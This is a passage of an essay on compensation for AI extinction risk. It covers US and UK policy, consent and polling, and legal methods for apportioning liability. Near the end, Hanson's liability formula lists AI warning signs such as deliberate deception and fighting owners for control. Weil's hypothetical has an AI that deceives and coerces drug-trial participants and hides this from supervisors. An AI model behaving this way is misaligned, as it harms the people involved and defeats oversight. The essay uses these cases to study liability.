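No treaty makes states answer for AI companies in this way. In the United States, the companies have mostly made promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and notes that "super intelligence" here just means AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."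 According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended, and to try to stop their systems from hacking into other systems.

Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the companies have since set themselves a deadline of 31 December to hire external auditors, with standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards to follow in January. The auditors may well find problems that the companies have missed, but under the accord the companies choose and hire them, whereas Article VI requires the state itself to authorise and supervise.

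The accord, which Trump signed as president, also makes it harder for the US government to deny any part in the risk. The government discussed safety with every leading developer and settled for voluntary promises, and in doing so it decided how much danger to allow. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't prove that the couple influenced policy, but it gives people outside the country a reason to doubt that the government weighed their safety impartially.

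Members of Congress have three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards.
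- **The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to the authorisation that Article VI requires for space.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, which is closer to continuing supervision. The government could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

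Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Most of it would take 18 months to come into force, although the government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt work. Its liability rule would make the developer, not the state, pay for harm that models cause to people, and would not cover the risk of that harm.

A state that could have stopped a model is responsible for allowing it, with or without a licence. Licensing models should therefore not increase what a government owes, though it might worry that approving each one would. The US government may in practice be approving models already, since Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If licensing keeps the most dangerous models from being built, it reduces the risk and so what the state owes.

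Britain has been much more open about the danger. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants countries to agree on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when it leads the G20 in 2027. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the government has committed another £500 million to testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

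The government's AI Security Institute had told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)), so a British government can't plead ignorance. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered to help them test their models, but he didn't order any of them to stop or delay anything. A medium-sized host state should seek an international agreement about companies it can't control, but seeking one does less to excuse allowing work that it could stop at home.

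### Whether the public agreed

An adult who freely agreed to run the risk has little claim to compensation for it, and an adult who helped impose it on others may owe them something. An American can't agree to the risk on the girl's behalf, just as an airline passenger who accepts the dangers of flying doesn't accept them for the people in the houses below.

Häggström reports a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If each person affected by a large engineering project could veto it, hardly any such project would go ahead. But if people can't opt out, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit projects that affect whole societies. He still thinks AI companies need the public's collective consent, which would take elections centred on AI risk and voters who understood it. Writing in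 August 2025, he thought neither existed.

If a project is too important to give everyone a veto, that is a reason to compensate the people it overrides. Governments already do this when they build roads. One farmer can't block a motorway by refusing to sell a field, so the government takes the field and pays him because it went ahead without his consent. The same reason for compensation applies if an AI company uses the dilemma to argue that consent is an impossible standard and that it therefore owes nothing to people who never agreed. The comparison has limits, since a life has no market price, unlike a field, and a government that needed to risk the farmer's life to build the road would have to find another route.

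By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI had become a campaign issue in the United States, and Democrats attacked the Trump administration for resisting regulation. But people vote on taxes, immigration and abortion too, so a vote for a candidate doesn't necessarily mean approval of that candidate's AI policy. Many voters also had no party they trusted on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

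Using AI doesn't amount to consent either. A person who pays for a chatbot agrees to its price and terms of service, not to a risk of extinction. Some people use AI because their employer tells them to. According to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, 43% of American employees in a Glassdoor survey viewed AI favourably, down from 81% in 2019. A subscriber may share a little of the responsibility because she gives the company money, but her $20 a month is a tiny part of its income, and she can't choose which research it funds. A pension saver whose fund automatically buys AI shares has agreed to even less.

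People do not accept the risk from AI just by saying nothing. Silence can count as consent when everyone knows about a proposal and can easily object, as when a chairman asks a meeting whether anyone is opposed. The philosopher David Hume denied that people consent to a government by staying in its country, and compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Nobody can escape the risk from AI by moving, since it is the same everywhere, and some people have never heard of it.

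When pollsters do ask Americans, most of them want AI to slow down. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026:

| Poll | People asked | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
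| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI, keep going or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep going, 5% move faster |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

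The wording of the question makes a large difference. When Quinnipiac's question mentioned evaluating safety, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 55% when CBS's question didn't mention it. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats wanted this but only 41% of Republicans did. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September also found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

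None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept a given chance of extinction in return for medical cures or money. Someone can think that AI is moving too fast and still want superintelligence eventually. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a more relevant study, in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

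A poll isn't a referendum, but these figures make it very hard to argue that the American public has agreed to the present course. They also weaken the case for blaming the public, since people who ask their government to restrain an industry and don't get their way are hardly complicit in what it does. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites another Reuters/Ipsos poll, from October, in which most voters wanted the government to write new rules.

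In a 2016 interview, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was planning a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why OpenAI's people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never created the board. Truthdig accuses Altman of lying, though he may have meant it and then dropped the idea. Either way, Altman, who now runs one of the leading AI companies, saw ten years ago that the rest of the world had a reason to want a vote.

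### People who had no way to agree

About a fifth of Americans are children, who can't vote. Parents can accept a risk on a child's behalf if it is for the child's own good, as they do before an operation. That doesn't allow them to accept a large risk of the child's death so that someone else can make money, and it doesn't make the child responsible for what the government did. An American six-year-old is as innocent as the girl in the village, yet she may spend her working life paying taxes towards the girl's compensation.

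Adults who opposed the race are in a similar position. An American who voted against every candidate who favoured it and marched outside OpenAI's offices did what she reasonably could and isn't to blame for the outcome, but she might still have to pay. If a city's bus injures a pedestrian, the city's taxpayers cover the compensation, including those who voted against the mayor, because the city owes the money as a body. A government could try to exempt dissenters, but ballots are secret, and many people would falsely claim to have dissented to avoid paying.

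This reasoning is much weaker in an autocracy. China has leading AI developers too, and its government could stop them, so the Chinese state may owe a great deal. But unlike the dissenting American, whose vote is at least counted, Chinese citizens can't vote their government out, and they take a serious risk if they protest. If the Chinese state has to pay, it should draw first on state-owned companies and the profits of the AI industry, and only then on ordinary taxpayers.

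People in countries with no AI developer have even less control. Those who live in democracies still can't vote in the elections of countries where AI is developed. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reported that developing countries at the United Nations called for a bigger part in writing the rules. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, report that Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI, while South Korea's president proposed a global hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits.

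These governments have mixed views on the technology. Pakistan supported slowing the development of the most advanced AI but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Wanting access to AI doesn't make Pakistan a risk imposer, any more than wanting to use a bridge makes someone responsible for how the builders treat their workers. The case is different for a government that tries to block a safety agreement until it gets better access, because it would be helping to prolong the danger.

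### What taxpayers would pay

Suppose each of the 8.2 billion people alive has a claim to $100, and one host state with 340 million people, about as many as the United States, has to pay a third of the total. The total is $820 billion, so the state owes about $273 billion, or $804 for each of its citizens.

Each citizen is also one of the exposed people, so she receives $100 herself. About $33 of it comes from the state's payment, and the other $67 comes from whoever pays the remaining two thirds. She therefore pays $704 more than she receives. Of the state's $273 billion, about $11 billion returns to its own citizens and $262 billion goes abroad.

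If the state instead compensated only its own citizens, it would collect an average of $100 per person and pay each person $100, so the average person would gain nothing and lose only the cost of administration. Individuals could still gain or lose, because taxes depend on income. Someone who paid ten times the average tax would contribute $1,000 and get $100 back. That might be a good policy, but it takes the most from people with high incomes, whether they run an AI company or a dental practice. For a domestic payment to work as compensation for risk, the government would have to raise the money from the companies and people who created the danger.

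The Liability Convention doesn't apply to damage that a launching state causes to its own nationals, perhaps for a similar reason. They have to rely on their own country's laws, and if their government pays them, the money comes from their own and their neighbours' taxes. Foreigners paid no taxes to the launching state and had no vote there.

The cost to each citizen also depends on the host state's population. If a state with 1.4 billion people owed the same third, each citizen would pay about $195 instead of $804, though the state would be no less responsible. Citizens of a small host state could face an enormous bill for a company that most of them have nothing to do with, which is another reason to charge the company first.

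A claim of $100 is also far too small if the danger is real. For a 1% risk, the claim was about $100,000 per person. The same state would then owe $804,000 for every citizen, which adds up to roughly nine years of US GDP. No government could raise that from today's taxpayers. It would have to wait for the enormous growth that Bostrom and colleagues imagine, or borrow and let later taxpayers repay the loan.

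Future people could therefore end up paying after all. In 2010, Germany made its last payment on bonds it had sold to fund reparations for the First World War, when almost nobody from the time of the war was still alive. An American born in 2060 could likewise inherit her government's debt to the girl.

This has some merit, because she will also inherit the country's roads, universities and courts, and perhaps a large part of the wealth from AI, much like the AI founder's granddaughter. But a child can't refuse to be born American, whereas heirs can usually refuse an estate whose debts exceed its assets. A government that borrows to compensate the girl should therefore leave its later citizens at least enough to cover the loan. Even if it does, the debt belongs to one country, so it gives the girl no claim on a child born in Azerbaijan in 2060 or on a settler born in another galaxy.

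## How to divide the bill

Several companies and at least two governments could owe the girl in the village compensation for the same danger. Someone then has to decide how much each should pay, and who bears the shortfall if one of them doesn't pay.

Two hypothetical AI companies together owe one person $100. One is an established firm that adds 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, takes every reasonable precaution and earns 90% of the industry's profits. The other is a newcomer that adds 6 points, skips most precautions and earns the remaining 10%.

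| What the shares follow | Established firm pays | Newcomer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the risk | $25 | $75 |
| Fault | $0 | $100 |
| Gain | $90 | $10 |

A rule based on control might charge someone other than the two firms. A government that could have stopped both firms, or a single supplier that made the chips they both needed, would have had more power over the total risk than either firm did.

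The rules also give different results for real polluters. *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens* (Page 2011) compares Germany and Australia. By Page's figures, Germany emitted about 890 tonnes of carbon dioxide per present-day inhabitant between 1900 and 2004, and Australia about 580. But Australians were slightly richer, so each of them would owe more under a rule based on wealth.

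Dividing by fault also requires deciding how much of a careless company's risk to count. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, imagine two firms that are each allowed to emit 10 units of pollution but actually emit 15 and 25. The damage equals the square of the total, or 1,600. It would have been 1,225 if the first firm had kept to its 10 units, and 625 if that firm had emitted nothing. The first firm therefore added 975 to the damage, of which 375 came from exceeding its limit. An AI company that added 3 points of risk when a careful one would have added 1 could likewise offer to pay for only 2. Fletcher, who would make even a careful pilot pay for the house he crashes into, would presumably charge the company for all 3.

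Under any of these rules, if the newcomer goes bankrupt, the type of liability determines who bears the loss. Suppose the shares follow contribution to the risk, so the established firm owes $25 and the newcomer owes $75. Under proportionate liability, the girl collects $25 from the established firm and loses the rest. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $100 from the established firm, which then has to try to recover $75 from the newcomer.

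### Shares of risk and shares of the market

English judges had to choose between these two kinds of liability in an asbestos case, *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), which reached the House of Lords. Barker had died after developing mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. He had breathed in asbestos dust for six weeks in 1958 at one company, for about six months in 1962 at another, and for at least three short periods later as a self-employed plasterer. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the cancer. The first company was insolvent, so the lower courts ordered the second, by then called Corus, to pay all the damages minus 20% for Barker's carelessness about his own safety. The House of Lords decided that Corus should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. The majority was four to one, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Damages in an indivisible injury case*.

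One of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, compared the risk to a raffle, in which someone who buys a whole book of tickets has a separate and larger chance of winning than someone who buys one. He suggested that the most practical measure might be how long each employer had exposed the worker, perhaps adjusted for the intensity of the exposure and the type of asbestos.

An equivalent for AI could start with the computing power that each company used to train its most advanced models, and then adjust for how capable and how poorly controlled those models were. This suits the girl's moral claim because it divides the risk itself, though she would still fail in court for lack of an injury. But the risks from different companies may not add up as neatly as the chances of raffle tickets, of which only one can win. Two companies may rely on the same untested safety method, for example. If the method fails,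 it fails for both of them, so the second company adds little to the danger that the first has already created.

American judges had tried a different measure, market share. Judith Sindell said that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug for preventing miscarriages, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years nobody could find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California ruled by four to three that each company she sued should pay in proportion to its share of DES sales, unless it could show that it hadn't made those pills. One company had already been dismissed from the case because it began making DES only after she was born. For the rule to apply, Sindell had to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and those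 companies could bring other makers into the case.

The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay for an injury it probably had nothing to do with. The majority replied that each company would pay for roughly the injuries its own pills caused. This argument is strongest when there are many victims, because a company that made 10% of the pills probably caused about 10% of the injuries, and it pays 10% of the damages in each of thousands of cases.

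Dividing compensation by market share makes much less sense for AI. The DES pills were identical, whereas one company's model may be far more dangerous than another's. Extinction could also happen only once, so mistakes about who caused it would never average out over many cases. Under a rule based on sales, a company would owe nothing for a dangerous model it never sold.

### "Someone else would have built it"

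The but-for test, the usual legal test of causation, could let rival AI companies all avoid owing compensation. Under this test, a company causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without its act. If a rival would have built the same system anyway and created the same 10% risk, the company can argue that it owes nothing, and the rival can make the same argument.

*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a well-known example of what lawyers call overdetermined harm. Two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire would have been enough by itself. Each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned down without their fire, so neither is liable under the but-for test.

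The test can also fail when nobody does enough damage alone. In an example that Ferey and Dehez take from the legal scholar Michael Green, 21 defendants each expose the same person to 5 units of asbestos, and 100 units are enough to cause cancer. If any one defendant had not exposed the victim, the other 20 would still have supplied 100 units. Similarly, 21 investors who each put $5 billion into an AI project that needs $100 billion could each say that the project would have gone ahead without them.

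Lando and Schweizer show that the test can also encourage carelessness. Suppose two companies could each make their models safe for $1 billion, and that if either fails to, the result is $10 billion of damage. A company whose rival is careful has good reason to be careful too, since it would otherwise pay the whole $10 billion. But if its rival is careless, the damage will happen anyway and the company won't have to pay for it, so spending the $1 billion gains it nothing. Two companies that expect each other to be careless will therefore both be careless. If careless companies had to share the cost of the damage, each company would save at least $5 billion by spending $1 billion, whatever its rival did.

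The excuse also rests on a misreading of the girl's complaint. She objects to facing a 10% risk when she should face none, and the companies together expose her to it. A burglar who takes a television owes the householder for it even if a second burglar was waiting outside to take it. Likewise, under Caney's group version of the polluter-pays principle, the companies can't avoid what they jointly owe by blaming each other.

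Besides, a rival is rarely a perfect replacement. Suppose it would have built the same system two years later. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research halves it every year, as in one of Bostrom's examples, the risk would have fallen to 5% by then, so the first company added 15 percentage points by building the system earlier. The company would also have to show that its rival would have worked just as fast without a competitor.

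Legal scholars have a test that handles the fires better. Something counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Each fire passes because it was enough alone. Each of the 21 asbestos defendants also passes, because any 20 of them supply exactly the 100 units needed to produce the harm, so each of the 20 is necessary. The test identifies who should pay but not how much each owes.

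### Two companies and a government

Under the but-for test, the shares can also total more than the whole harm. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses figures for lung cancer. The risk was 0.12% for people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those who only worked with asbestos, and 4.51% for those who did both. For someone who did both, not smoking would have removed 85% of the risk and avoiding asbestos would have removed 79%, which adds up to 164%.

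The Shapley value, a method from game theory, produces shares that always add up to exactly the whole. To calculate it, we add the causes one at a time, assign each the risk it adds, and average the results over every possible order. Smoking adds 0.83 points if it comes before asbestos and 3.84 if it comes after, for an average of about 2.34 points, or 52% of the 4.51-point total. Asbestos gets 46%, and 3% is the risk the worker would have had without either exposure. Luo and colleagues reach the same shares by dividing responsibility equally in every case where both exposures played a part.

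Suppose that a government, G, hosts two AI companies, A and B. Either company can create a 10% risk of extinction, but only if G allows it. The second company adds no further risk because both rely on the same safety method. Without A, B would still create the whole risk, and vice versa, but without G there would be no risk. Under the but-for test, G therefore owes compensation for all 10 percentage points and the companies owe nothing.

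Finding the Shapley value involves going through all six orders in which the three could arrive. The last column shows the case where the companies' models have different weaknesses, so each company adds 5 points of its own.

| Order of arrival | Either company creates the whole risk | Each company adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| G, A, B | A adds 10 | A adds 5, B adds 5 |
| G, B, A | B adds 10 | B adds 5, A adds 5 |
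| A, G, B | G adds 10 | G adds 5, B adds 5 |
| A, B, G | G adds 10 | G adds 10 |
| B, G, A | G adds 10 | G adds 5, A adds 5 |
| B, A, G | G adds 10 | G adds 10 |
| **Average** | **G 6.67, A 1.67, B 1.67** | **G 5, A 2.5, B 2.5** |

If G and either company are enough to create the risk, G adds the whole risk in four of the six orders and each company adds it in one. If the payment for a 10% risk is $1.11 million, the girl would receive about $741,000 from G and $185,000 from each company. Ferey and Dehez get the same proportions for three firms that poison a fish pond, where one firm's chemicals are essential and either of the other two can supply the rest. They think it would hardly be fair to charge the essential firm for everything, as the but-for test does.

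If each company adds its own 5 points, then under the but-for test G would owe compensation for 10 points and each company for 5, a total of 20 points for a 10-point risk. Under the Shapley value, the companies pay more than before because each now adds risk even when the other is already involved.

The real world has more than one host government. Suppose that G can stop only A, and a second government, H, can stop only B. This is much closer to the position of the United States and China. If either pair can create the whole 10% risk, none of the four owes anything under the but-for test. Under the Shapley value, each owes compensation for 2.5 percentage points of the risk, so a government can't avoid its share by arguing that a rival abroad could have created the same risk.

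### What the Shapley value leaves out

The shares depend heavily on who is on the list. With one company and one government, each pays 5 points. With two interchangeable companies, the companies pay 3.33 points between them, and with ten they pay only 0.91, while G pays the other 9.09. The excuse that someone else would have built it therefore still lowers a company's share, though not to zero, because each new competitor makes the others less important. In the example with two companies, adding a supplier whose chips both need halves the companies' shares to 0.83 points each, while G and the supplier pay 4.17 each.

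*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) warns against comparing shares across game models, because a share measures a player's responsibility relative to the other players in one particular game. Dividing the bill between the government and the industry first is one way to make the number of competitors matter less. Each then pays 5 points however many companies there are, and the companies divide the industry's half among themselves. Somebody still has to decide to treat the industry as one party.

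A long list of parties also makes the shares hard to calculate, because 30 parties can form more than a billion different groups. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a quick way to calculate similar shares, but only for its own model of how losses spread. It assumes that parties who suffer losses without causing any owe nothing, which would include the girl.

The method doesn't charge future people either, because a party pays nothing if it adds nothing to the risk in any order. Ferey and Dehez give the example of a driver who is speeding on a distant highway while three other people push a parked car off a mountain. People born after the transition contribute no more to the risk than that driver does to the loss of the car. This won't persuade someone who thinks that those who gain should pay, since using the Shapley value in this way already assumes that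 each party's share should depend on what it caused.

The method also ignores fault and knowledge. A and B would still pay 1.67 points each if A hid its test results while B published them. G would pay 6.67 points whether it had encouraged the companies or they had deceived it about the danger. A second article by Ferey and Dehez, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), connects a weighted version of the method to American legal guidance, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

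The standard weighted formula was meant for successive injuries, and it can give the wrong result when two parties could each do all the damage. Suppose company A is three times as much to blame as company B or G. The formula charges A 1.5 points, B 3 and G 5.5, so A pays less than it would with equal weights. This happens because A's extra weight makes it more likely to come last in the order the formula uses, by which time B has usually created the whole risk. It would be more sensible to divide the 3.33 points that the companies owe together under equal weights according to blame, which gives A 2.5 points and B 0.83.

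### Whether users should pay a third

Climate researchers have already tried to divide a worldwide bill. In *Time to pay the piper*, Grasso and Heede (2023) use a survey of 738 economists to estimate that climate damage between 2025 and 2050 will cost $99 trillion, and they attribute about $70 trillion of that to fossil fuels. They divide this equally among the companies that produce the fuels, the people and businesses that burn them, and the political authorities that should have reduced emissions, so that each group owes $23.2 trillion. They argue that equal shares are simple and that there is "no objective basis" for giving the groups different weights.

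Within the producers' third, each company's share is based on its emissions since 1988, because Grasso and Heede think nobody could plead scientific uncertainty after that. State-owned companies in poorer countries get a discount. Saudi Aramco would pay $1.11 trillion, Gazprom would pay half its share, or $522 billion, and Coal India would pay nothing. Together, the 21 largest producers would pay $5.44 trillion, or about $209 billion a year. Without the discounts, they would owe about $8.3 trillion.

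Some of this would work for AI. A company's share could depend on what it built after the date when it could no longer plead ignorance. But equal thirds make sense only if users cause much of the damage. Drivers who burn half as much petrol halve the emissions from their cars. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has almost no effect on the risk of extinction. Ordinary customers also have no say in whether companies let AI build its own successors, which is the danger that worries Hubinger.

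There is plenty of evidence that users have less control over AI than companies or governments do. Without such evidence, it might be reasonable to charge the three groups equally. If a billion people used AI and had to pay a third of the $820 trillion owed for a 1% risk, each would owe about $273,000, well over twice the $100,000 each is owed for being exposed to the risk. Grasso (2024) criticises fossil fuel companies for blaming consumers, and an AI company that passed a third of its bill to its customers would be doing much the same.

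A few customers have real control over the risk. A business that rents thousands of copies of a model to automate its own AI research is helping to create the danger, and should pay compensation as a developer would.

Ordinary users could still owe something for what they gain. In *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, Barry and Kirby mention that a rule based on gain can reach people whose individual acts make no difference to the harm. That might justify a small tax on using AI, but the amount would depend on how much each user had gained, not on a third of the debt.

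### When nobody can measure the shares

The lung cancer shares come from records of real people. There are no such records for extinction, so any precise share for an AI company would be partly a guess about what its rivals and its government would have done without it.

Even with good records, a court can sometimes calculate only a range for each party's share. Suppose it divided responsibility equally when the cancer needed both smoking and asbestos, but charged the employer in full when either would have been enough. The court couldn't tell from the four cancer rates how often each case happens. By Luo and colleagues' formulas, the employer's share could be anywhere from 46% to 52%. In the example with one government, someone who doesn't know how far the companies' risks overlap can say only that G owes between 5 and 6.67 points and each company between 1.67 and 2.5. Charging everyone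 the lower figure would raise 8.33 of the 10 points now, and G and the companies could argue about the other 1.67 later.

A default share is simpler. The Principles of European Tort Law, which Ferey and Dehez quote, presume equal shares when several activities probably contributed to some damage and nobody can say which part each caused. But equal shares can be unfair. In an example from *Responsibility and blame*, two people dump rubbish and a formal measure makes them equally responsible, although the one who dumped 900 pounds seems to deserve more blame. For AI developers, shares based on computing power would be a better default.

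Companies should be able to reduce a default share by producing evidence. Lando and Schweizer read American legal guidance as stricter. Once the victim has shown that a defendant caused some of the harm, the defendant is treated as having caused all of it unless there is evidence for dividing it. Such a rule would give AI companies a strong reason to release their test results.

The remaining option is to collect the full amount from one party and let it recover the others' shares from them. Parliament chose this for mesothelioma in the *Compensation Act 2006*, less than three months after the decision in Barker. A victim can claim full compensation from any responsible party, which can then seek contributions from the others, normally according to how long each exposed the victim to asbestos.

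The difference can be large. The House of Lords heard Barker's case together with that of a Mr Patterson, who had worked for four negligent employers. Two of them, which together accounted for 83.22% of his exposure, were insolvent. With proportionate shares, the two solvent employers would each pay about 8% of the damages, and his family would lose the rest. Under the Act, a family like his can collect full damages from either solvent employer. But At Work Partnership's *Legal News* describes a later case in which someone with lung cancer from asbestos could recover only part of the damages, because the Act doesn't cover that disease.

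Full liability can be harsh on a minor contributor. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held an employer liable for all the damages, even though its asbestos had raised the risk of mesothelioma by only about 18% above the background level, as Luo and colleagues report.

Lord Hoffmann thought it unfair to make an employer guarantee other people's debts when there was only a small chance that it had caused the cancer. Company A could object similarly if each company added 5 percentage points of risk, because making it pay for all 10 would make it B's guarantor. But if either company alone was enough to create the 10% risk, A created all of it with G's permission and has little reason to object if the girl asks it for the whole payment. She can fairly ask G for the whole payment in both cases, since none of the risk would exist without G's permission.

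A host government is also in the best position to get the money back. Unlike the girl, it can tax the companies, demand their records and negotiate with other governments. It could pay her first and then argue with A and B about how far their risks overlapped. But if the companies run out of money before the argument is settled, G's taxpayers will bear the loss, so G should start collecting while the companies can still pay.

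## Making companies pay more than they own

An AI company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with $500 billion can build a model that might do $500 billion of damage, or a more powerful one that might do $50 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to choose the safer model. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay the damages it owes. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that such a company takes too little care and doesn't fully compensate its victims.

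Extinction is the extreme case, since no court would be left to order compensation. In episode 28 of AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI risk, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. On average the company gains $50 billion. If each of 8.2 billion lives is worth $10 million, the world loses $82 billion on average, so the project is a bad bet for everyone else. The company's owners would die too, but their deaths are a tiny part of that loss.

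Stricter liability alone can't make companies pay more than they own. A model law described in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for disasters that kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The outline doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so victims could collect only what the developers had. Geistfeld also warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raises their insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth.

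Insurance has limits too. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that one company can buy at most $20 billion of coverage. He estimates that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, enough for 110,000 deaths at the same value.

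### Charging for near misses

For every AI system that escaped human control and killed everyone, there would probably be many that tried and failed. Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* proposes making companies pay heavily for the failures. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that nobody can stop it.) After an accident, the company would owe

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

*D* is the damages and *H* is the harm the victims suffered. *N* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. Seven concern the AI system: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently. Lawmakers would choose *M* and *F*. *M* must be above zero and makes even a nearly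 harmless accident expensive. *F* must be above 1 and sets how fast the damages grow.

Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 3, and an AI system does $10 million of harm. The company owes $11 million if there were no warning signs, $891 million if there were four, and about $72 billion if there were all eight. Hanson would make the liability strict and require companies to insure against it. He is less worried about extinction than many people, and he likes the rule because it would cost little if the danger turned out to be small.

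Weil finds the formula arbitrary. It gives all the signs equal weight, and many of them are matters of degree. A jury might have to decide whether a model that wrote part of its successor's code was "improving itself", and in the example above a yes would triple the amount owed. Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil expects they would keep a lot of it.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that companies pay for near misses in proportion to the catastrophe they risked. He imagines an AI system running a trial of a dangerous drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages are $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance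 of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. The company therefore pays each participant another $20 million in punitive damages, which courts sometimes add to compensation for the injury itself.

If one system causes several kinds of accident, they have to share the bill. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the amount that each plaintiff should receive:

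*S* = *N* × (*C*P/*C*T) × (*E*P/*E*A).

- *S* is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect damages afterwards. (It has nothing to do with Hanson's *N*.)
- *C*P is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *C*T is the total expected harm for which people can sue and collect.
- *E*P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the larger risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*P is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
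- *E*A is the average of this measure over all the harms for which people can sue.

Suppose the system in the drug trial also made an accounting mistake that cost a hospital $10 million. Preventing accounting mistakes would do little to reduce the larger risk, so *E*P is 0.2 for the hospital and 1 for the participants, and *E*A is 0.6. Each participant gets about $16.7 million and the hospital gets $333 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it goes to the participants, whose injuries were more closely related to the catastrophe.

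Weil applies the same method to a system that creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Its developer would owe a millionth of the cost of human extinction, divided among all the accidents connected with that risk. The total is $82 billion if only people alive now are counted.

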